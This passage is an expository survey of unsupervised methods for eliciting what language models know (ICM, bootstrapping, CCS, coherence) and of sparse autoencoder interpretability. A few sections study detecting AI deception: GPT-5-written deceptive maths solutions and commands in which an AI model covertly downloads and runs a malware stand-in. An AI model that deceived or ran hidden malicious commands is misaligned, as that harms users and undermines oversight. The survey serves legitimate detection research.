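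P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. This sum is called mutual predictability, and its maximum is 0. If the labels all follow one rule that the model recognises, the model can predict the hidden label from the visible ones, so the score is high. Random labels score low because they follow no rule.

Labelling everything "True" also makes each label easy to predict. ICM therefore counts contradictions, I(D). Two solutions to one problem with different final answers cannot both be correct, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full objective is

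U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

Four statements illustrate the objective. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking unit tests (cheating on the small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. Statements 1 and 2 need different labels to avoid a contradiction, and so do 3 and 4. A model with an ordinary concept of harmlessness groups honesty with correct code, so it predicts that statements 2 and 4 have the same label. It also assigns a higher probability to "True" than to "False" for both, because it has learned what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore use the wording of the task to determine which side is true, whereas CCS needs extra information to choose the sign.

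The table scores three sets of labels, using invented probabilities.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The last row contains two contradictions, and the formula counts each twice. The row still gets the best score because, with α = 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs a few contradictions. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising U(D) left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

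### The search

A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM builds up one set gradually:

1. Choose a few examples at random (typically eight), label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that could contradict a labelled one get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
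4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the highest U(D).
5. Accept the change if U(D) has risen. If it has fallen by an amount d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T).

T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U(D) by 5 at the first step, but only a 2% chance at the thousandth. Early on, it can therefore escape a poor set of labels by making it temporarily worse.

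In an example from Wen and colleagues, "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are both labelled true, and the new claim is "5 + 5 = 10". The repair step compares labelling the new claim false with labelling it true and changing "5 + 5 = 8" to false. The second option fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the search corrects its earlier mistake. Accuracy on one task fell only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, but the search often got stuck when they labelled the whole dataset at random at the start.

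### Results against correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 models. The first is to say whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K), and the second is to say whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is correct (TruthfulQA). The third is to say which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and the fourth is to say which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that learned from different labels, and for CCS.

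| Task | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 67 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 63 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | not tested |

CCS did much worse than ICM, even though Wen and colleagues used correct labels to choose its best layer and sign. Part of the gap may be because CCS fits only a linear probe, while training on ICM's labels can change the whole model.

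In the Alpaca task, the human training labels came from one person per example, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's better result therefore means only that it predicted the majority's opinion better than training on individual opinions did. The blog task is stronger evidence that the method can go beyond human ability, because the bloggers had stated their gender and human annotators identified it correctly only 60% of the time.

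The results might also mean only that these models tolerate errors in their training labels. To check this, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models learned considerably less from these labels. ICM's errors seem to fit the model's own understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from. But labels that consistently followed a mistaken concept would also be easier to learn from.

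Removing the consistency rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without the rule almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability, and that the rule mainly keeps the search from ending this way.

They also trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Production examples are too long to fit together in one prompt, so a modified ICM splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all parts but one, and relabels the remaining part. This method labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant to get high scores from it.

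Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the ICM assistant about as highly on average as one whose reward model was trained on human labels. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. When the reward models were tested directly, the ICM one beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% but lost to one trained on 5,000. ICM slightly outperformed human labels with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its advantage did not grow with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues expect the advantage to return once models are superhuman at the tasks.

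### How much do simpler methods achieve?

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. They first put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples probably help by making the task and its format clearer. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of what correct labels achieved.

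Next they tried bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples:

1. Ask the model to label some examples without any help.
2. Put eight of these predictions into a prompt, half of them "True" and half "False", and ask for labels for new examples.
3. Use 128 of the new predictions as the examples for the test questions.

The researchers also enforced consistency after each round. For example, when a maths problem had several solutions, they kept the label "True" only for the answer the model was most confident in. This combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A version that fine-tuned the model closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly because the model chooses new labels in light of earlier ones. Most of ICM's success on these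 tasks therefore doesn't require its objective or its search.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule in the original experiment used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together. Suppose the question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and the proposed answers are London, Rome and Moscow. All three are wrong, so the rule forces them to have the same label. If the model correctly labels one as wrong, the rule makes the other two labels correct as well. Wen and colleagues' test without the rule suggests that the leak explains only part of the 90.9%, but the original experiment was not fully unsupervised.

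ICM was also difficult to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues used the published code and the original settings, and saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75%, then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels, a user can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the search there. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that reward a model for confidence or agreement with itself. But one of Wen's co-authors replicated the original findings with separate code on another model, so the failed attempt does not refute them.

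The near-match with correct labels also depends on the size of the dataset. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, which its own labels cannot do. They did not test ICM at this scale. The computation ICM needs grows with the square of the number of examples, and labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips.

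### Salience

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, exactly one mentioned the sun, and that poem counted as the better one. The instructions were only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance.

The sun rule is simple, and a model that saw enough correct labels could probably infer it. The correct labels would then predict one another very well and score highly on the objective. But nothing directs the search towards them, because the model doesn't connect the sun with the quality of a poem. Many concepts can score highly on mutual predictability, and which of them ICM finds depends on which one the prompt makes salient to that model.

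Truth may be salient when the prompt asks whether a sum is right, but common belief could be just as salient on questions that most people get wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to questions where the benchmark's correct answer is what people think. On Norm Bank, a collection of moral judgements by crowdworkers, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for each of the four models tested. On a second benchmark, agreement for Llama 3.1 8B was 86% on everyday morality, about 80% on questions of duty and justice, and only 60% on utilitarian questions, such as which of two experiences is more pleasant.

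Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning, but a model could get the same scores by representing what most people would say. Either way, ICM can recover human opinion without labels, and its objective doesn't prevent this when the prompt is about facts.

### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a model can improve without labels. In this theory, the supervision comes from pretraining, and methods such as ICM and bootstrapping apply it to new questions.

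They define the coherence of a set of answers by placing the questions in any order and finding the probability that the model gives to each answer, given the answers before it. Coherence is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities. Since the probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole set, coherence is the logarithm of that joint probability. In terms of data compression, an ideal code based on the model needs 20 bits to describe a set with a coherence of −20, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description.

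Their example has two questions, which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Suppose 30% of people use mayonnaise on both. The others use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise is then the least likely answer to each question taken separately, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, so answering the questions separately would miss that mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

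ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence, because it predicts each answer from all the others and not just from the earlier ones. Suppose that only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both and that the other four combinations share the remaining 99% equally. Each mayonnaise answer still implies the other with certainty, so the pair gets a perfect mutual predictability score of 0, while mustard and ketchup gets −2. But mustard and ketchup scores higher on coherence, with −2.0 compared to −6.6 for mayonnaise on both. A set of claims that support one another but are improbable as a whole, as in an elaborate conspiracy theory, can therefore score well on mutual predictability and badly on coherence.

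The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. That is true of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but only approximately true of language models, whose predictions can depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues do not know how large the resulting error is.

They prove that short descriptions limit how misleading a small sample of correct labels can be. Let N be the number of randomly chosen questions with known answers, and χ the coherence of a set of answers to all the questions. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the N known ones by at most

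√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, this margin at 95% confidence is 32 percentage points if N is 1,000 and 10 points if N is 10,000. The formula gives no guarantee if N is zero.

The main theorem concerns choosing answers that combine high accuracy on the known questions with a short description. It gives a lower bound on accuracy, which is highest when the model used for the descriptions is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. They stress that the bound concerns extreme worst cases, that another method could do better on typical problems, and that they have not compared the alternatives experimentally.

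Methods like ICM have no known answers for the task. For these methods, Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretraining data takes the place of the N labelled questions. They add that the guarantee no longer holds if the new questions are unrelated to that data. Questions beyond human ability could be unrelated to it.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that the most coherent answers might be false. They argue that pretraining makes most such answers improbable, because false answers conflict with much of what the model has read. This is a reasonable reply for fringe beliefs, but it is weaker for errors that most writers share, because a model trained on their text will assign those errors high probability. Qiu and colleagues themselves leave open whether the available information determines a single best set of answers.

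Their experiments are preliminary. In one, Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. In another experiment, a very small model rated honest and deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, all written by GPT-5. The model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately, but the honest ones scored higher on how much solutions to related problems supported one another. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and Qiu and colleagues do not know whether the same measure would catch deception that arises in other ways.

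### Three harder conditions

Most of these experiments use datasets that favour unsupervised methods. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Shrivastava's, point out that these datasets often have three properties that help: no feature is more salient than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each property.

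They tested bootstrapped few-shot labelling, CCS, the top principal component, a probe trained with labels on an easier task, and some combinations described below. They used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of ICM, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model or methods that train a strong model on a weaker one's labels.

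**Salient distractions.** The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers picked one of the two at random and mentioned in the prompt that a professor had given its answer. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think that an authority's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, which would fit the earlier experiments with Alice's views.

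Distractions also occur in real data. In a dataset of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, factual correctness was unrelated to whether a statement leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly predicted leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly every method still agreed more with the leaning labels than with the factual ones. The only exceptions were ensembles of principal components. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Describing the target in the prompt was therefore not enough to make these methods find it.

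Centring the activations should leave CCS with nothing to find when all the claims are true or all are false. On GSM8K, CCS and the top principal component did get much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. Surprisingly, they did at least as well as usual when every solution was wrong.

A more realistic task was detecting malicious computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and in the malicious ones an AI model had secretly downloaded and run a harmless stand-in for malware. A method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. Results were already poor with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to distractions such as text length.

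**Unanswerable questions.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in all scores that comes from differences among the maths scores. If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and every opinion 0, this share is 100%. If half the opinions instead score 0.9 and half −0.9, it falls to 55%.

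All the unsupervised methods, and those that used easy labels, stayed below 60%, even though some were good at telling right from wrong maths. CCS largely separated maths from politics, a difference that has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels were confident and followed a clear pattern, but the political questions had no correct answers.

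### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in case the most salient direction is the wrong one. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and added them one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on most examples. The second uses labels from an easy task. They either trained one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, or gave probes that did well on the easy task more weight in an ensemble.

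Both sometimes helped. For example, ensembles of principal components avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity in the online comments. No method did well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito and colleagues' normalisation by cluster on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, but it made little difference.

Training only on easy labels is called easy-to-hard generalisation. The easy labels came from Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. This probe never uses the unlabelled examples, so their imbalance doesn't affect it. On the malicious commands it scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, the best result with unbalanced data. With the 8-billion-parameter version it scored only 0.67, while CCS scored 0.75 with the same model and balanced data. Training on easy labels didn't remove the political distraction either.

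Evidence from ordinary training is also mixed. Some studies in 2024 found that models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured question difficulty by models' own performance and found that training on only easy or only hard data carried over poorly to other levels.

Even when a probe does carry over, its easy labels fit Christiano and colleagues' human simulator as well as their direct translator.

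## What does the sparsity assumption find, and what does it distort?

With the methods so far, researchers must choose in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can turn up features that nobody thought to look for. Researchers train it on activations from ordinary text, and it produces a dictionary of thousands of directions, each a candidate for something the model represents. In place of labels, this method relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

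### Superposition

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap slightly and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

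The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Discarding the negative reading still leaves the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are active.

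Overlap therefore does little harm as long as few features are active together. If the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as those on its spark, sparse features in superposition can in principle be recovered. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cautions that trained autoencoders can fail to recover them.

### The autoencoder and its loss

For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

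z = g(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b

W has one row for each dictionary entry and gives every entry a score. The vectors b and c are learned constants. The function g sets most scores to zero, and the remaining numbers are the strengths of the active entries. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the strengths in the code. Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary entry at 1. Otherwise the network could double the length of each entry and halve its strength, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

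The main variants differ in the function g. The table applies three versions to the scores 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5.

| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replace negative scores with 0 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | Keep only the k largest scores, if they are positive | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.5 | Keep scores above the threshold unchanged | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |

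ReLU alone leaves many small scores, so it needs the L1 penalty. The penalty also weakens entries that should be active. If a feature has strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the total loss is lowest when the code gives it a strength of 0.9. TopK needs no penalty because k directly limits the number of active entries. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. With any of these versions, researchers have to decide how many entries should be active on an average input, a number called L0.

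### How sparsity rewrites a hierarchy

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so the activation for a dog is animal + dog. A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs it by giving each a strength of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

If we now replace the "dog" entry with a merged one that points along animal + dog, the merged entry needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, because it has length 1 and the sum of the two directions has length √2. This reconstructs the dog just as perfectly, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The penalty for other animals stays the same, because they still use the "animal" entry. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss, provided that the "animal" entry is inactive on dogs. The encoder can ensure this by computing the strength of "animal" along the direction animal − dog, which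 gives 0 for a dog and 1 for any other animal.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "animal" entry still points in exactly the right direction, and a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would find cats, horses and birds, with no sign that it misses every dog. In their own proof, the merged entry can be longer than 1, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1. TopK has no L1 penalty, but merging still helps because it frees one of the k places for something else. A small experiment with BatchTopK produced the same pattern.

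Distortion can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one simulation where the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's entry stayed active when both were present, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. One entry in a public Google DeepMind autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words that activate it, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", which activated a separate entry for that word.

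The "short" entry pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main entry did. But it was also about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore does use first-letter information on "short", even though the entry that appears to represent that information is inactive. This answers the objection that the merged entry might be a better account of the model than the human categories.

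They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main entry is inactive and a single other entry is active in its place. It also needs a probe trained on labels to show where the main entry should have been active. For a property such as deception, where reliable labels are scarce, an entry could have similar gaps without anyone noticing.

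Sparsity can also remove the entries for specific concepts and keep only the entry for the general concept they share. Suppose a text mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, and each fruit's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus a remainder of length α that is at right angles to the others. Let the penalty be λ for each active entry. Coding k fruits separately gives a total penalty of kλ. Using only the "fruit" entry gives a penalty of λ plus a squared error of α²k, which is a lower total when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula, which predicted the change from separate to shared coding to within 15% in all 30 of the paper's synthetic settings.

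One remedy is to build the hierarchy into the method. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lets a child entry be active only when its parent is, and adds a condition that links the two in the reconstruction. The resulting autoencoder learned parent-child pairs much better than existing autoencoders did and stayed competitive on several standard benchmarks. But the method assumes more about the model than sparsity alone.

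### The wrong number of active entries

Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer whichever autoencoder has the lower error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this comparison can select the wrong dictionary.

In an invented example, 80% of French texts are also legal texts, the two features are at right angles with strength 1, and the autoencoder can use only one entry per text. A pure "French" entry leaves out the legal feature, so its average squared error is 0.8. An entry that points along French + 0.8 × legal has an error of 0.04 on the legal texts and 0.64 on the others, which averages 0.16. The mixed entry gives a much better reconstruction even though it represents the features less accurately.

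This also happened in a simulation with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 11 features were active at once. Autoencoders with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every entry mixed several features, but the error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. With an L0 of 18, many entries were still correct. Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. An entry for French poetry might therefore include a negative "Harry Potter" component, which corresponds to nothing the model represents.

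More training does not solve this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the expected error. In a smaller simulation that started from the correct dictionary, lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to make training move away from it. Starting with L0 too high and reducing it to the right value worked, but starting too low and raising it left many dictionary entries wrong.

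Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the dictionary's entries overlap, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. Mixed entries share components, so they overlap more. In the simulation, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 labelled classification tasks peaked near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

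The measure works best for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, since its minimum can be very broad. It also assumes that the true features are nearly at right angles. There may be no single right L0. In the earlier work on Gemma-2-2B, first-letter entries were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 100, and the best value differed from letter to letter. At an L0 of 750, some entries seemed active too often and others not often enough.

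### What each architecture can detect

The choice between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU also affects which concepts an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the function g as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in a permitted set. ReLU permits every list without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most k numbers be nonzero. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, that determines which entries are on.

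The permitted set determines the region of activations in which an entry can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an entry can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) gives the condition for ReLU: the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples must not touch the smallest one containing all the other examples. With TopK, only a fixed number of the largest entries stay active, so whether one entry is active depends on the others. This allows more flexible regions but works best for concepts that differ in angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of active entries, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

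Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored an F1 of 1 on a distant cluster and at most 0.5 on a near one. TopK scored similarly, and fairly poorly, on both. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

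They also designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose scores depend on the distance from an activation to a learned example point. Its best entries had an F1 score of 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. This was expected, because distance separates those clusters and SpaDE is built on the assumption that distance separates concepts. SpaDE also had the cleanest entries on activations from the image model DINOv2, which is more informative because the researchers hadn't designed the geometry there. But the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, whereas superposition is about many concepts being present at once. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentanglement, since in both cases a method succeeds only if its assumptions match the data.

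### Curved concepts

All these autoencoders describe a concept as a direction with a strength. Days of the week don't fit this description well because they form a cycle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days in a ring, and that years, temperatures and colours also lie along curves or curved surfaces, known as manifolds. The model seems to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually.

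A ring lies in a plane, so a few entries that span the plane could describe every day on the ring. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The opposite is shattering, where each part of the curve has its own entry. Dilution is between the two, where many overlapping entries are active and no small group is enough to rebuild the curve.

They trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer of the model, with 64, 128 or 256 active entries, and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance (the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces). None represented the curves compactly, since accuracy kept improving as they added entries well beyond the number of dimensions a curve occupies. When the curve represented calendar years, some entries were active for years with the same last digit and others for years in the same decade, so a researcher who examined one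 entry alone would have little reason to suspect a timeline.

The curve is still present in the group of entries as a whole, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such groups without labels. They looked for entries that are active together, or exclude each other, more than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the entries' directions did not work, because entries for neighbouring parts of a curve needn't point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, since entries that respond to several concepts blur the pattern.

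Curvature may also explain why repeated training gives different dictionaries. Seven entries spaced around a ring can reconstruct it about as well after we shift them all by half the gap between neighbors, so each training run may find a different arrangement.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries vary when only the random seed for the initial weights changes. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

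Only 30% of the entries were shared between training runs for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one of about 33,000 on Pythia-160M. Adding more runs helped only slowly, and with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries still appeared in just one. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

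Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So even an entry with a clear meaning may not reappear in another run, and any single run misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

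They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption becomes more common as k falls, while disagreement between seeds becomes less common. Absorption can also occur when seeds agree. The training objective favors merging "dog" with "animal" in every run, so two dictionaries can agree perfectly and both have an "animal" entry that misses dogs.

Results also vary greatly with the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK dictionaries at each of three sparsity levels on the small model Pythia-70M. They counted an entry as stable if both other dictionaries contained a similar one. At k = 64, 64% of entries were stable, compared with 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most entries at k = 256 were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

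An L0 that suits one model may be far too high for another. The advice to use an L0 near 200 came from larger models. Activations in Pythia-70M have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active entries is hardly sparse.

Lim and colleagues also found a way to identify stable entries with less computation, using a classifier that needs only six statistics from a single run. At k = 64, it ranked a random stable entry above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic, how closely an entry's nearest neighbours in the dictionary resembled it, reached 82%, while how often an entry was active reached only 61%. Entries in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, which the researchers had not expected. Matching entries usually responded to the same tokens, so chance matches in crowded regions do not fully explain this result. Training the classifier still requires several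 runs of at least one model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

### What the unstable features contain

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. The average entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group hardly ever did, and few fell in between. The overlap is much higher than in Llama 3 8B, but GPT-2 is a far smaller model and these dictionaries had only 16,384 entries.

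The unstable entries mattered much less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, so the researchers compensated by switching off four times as many of them. This still had only a small effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions, while switching off the stable entries did far more damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries also tended to mention surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable entries.

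Although the individual entries changed from run to run, they spanned largely the same subspace. The main directions of the unstable entries in one dictionary accounted for much of the variation among those in another. This is the same rotation problem that occurs in independent component analysis. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect by planting features in artificial data. Autoencoders recovered the subspace containing those features but not the features themselves.

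For GPT-2, the subspace is not very specific. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable entries occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two sets of directions that each fill more than half of the space will overlap substantially anyway. The result shows that much of the disagreement between seeds is more orderly than random noise, but it doesn't identify any particular feature to interpret.

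### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Some methods add constraints so that fewer dictionaries fit. Wang and colleagues put the entries in order and train the first one, the first two, and so on to reconstruct as much as they can. On Gemma-2-2B, the order was more consistent between runs than in similar autoencoders that order their entries only in groups. The leading entries were also more stable, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

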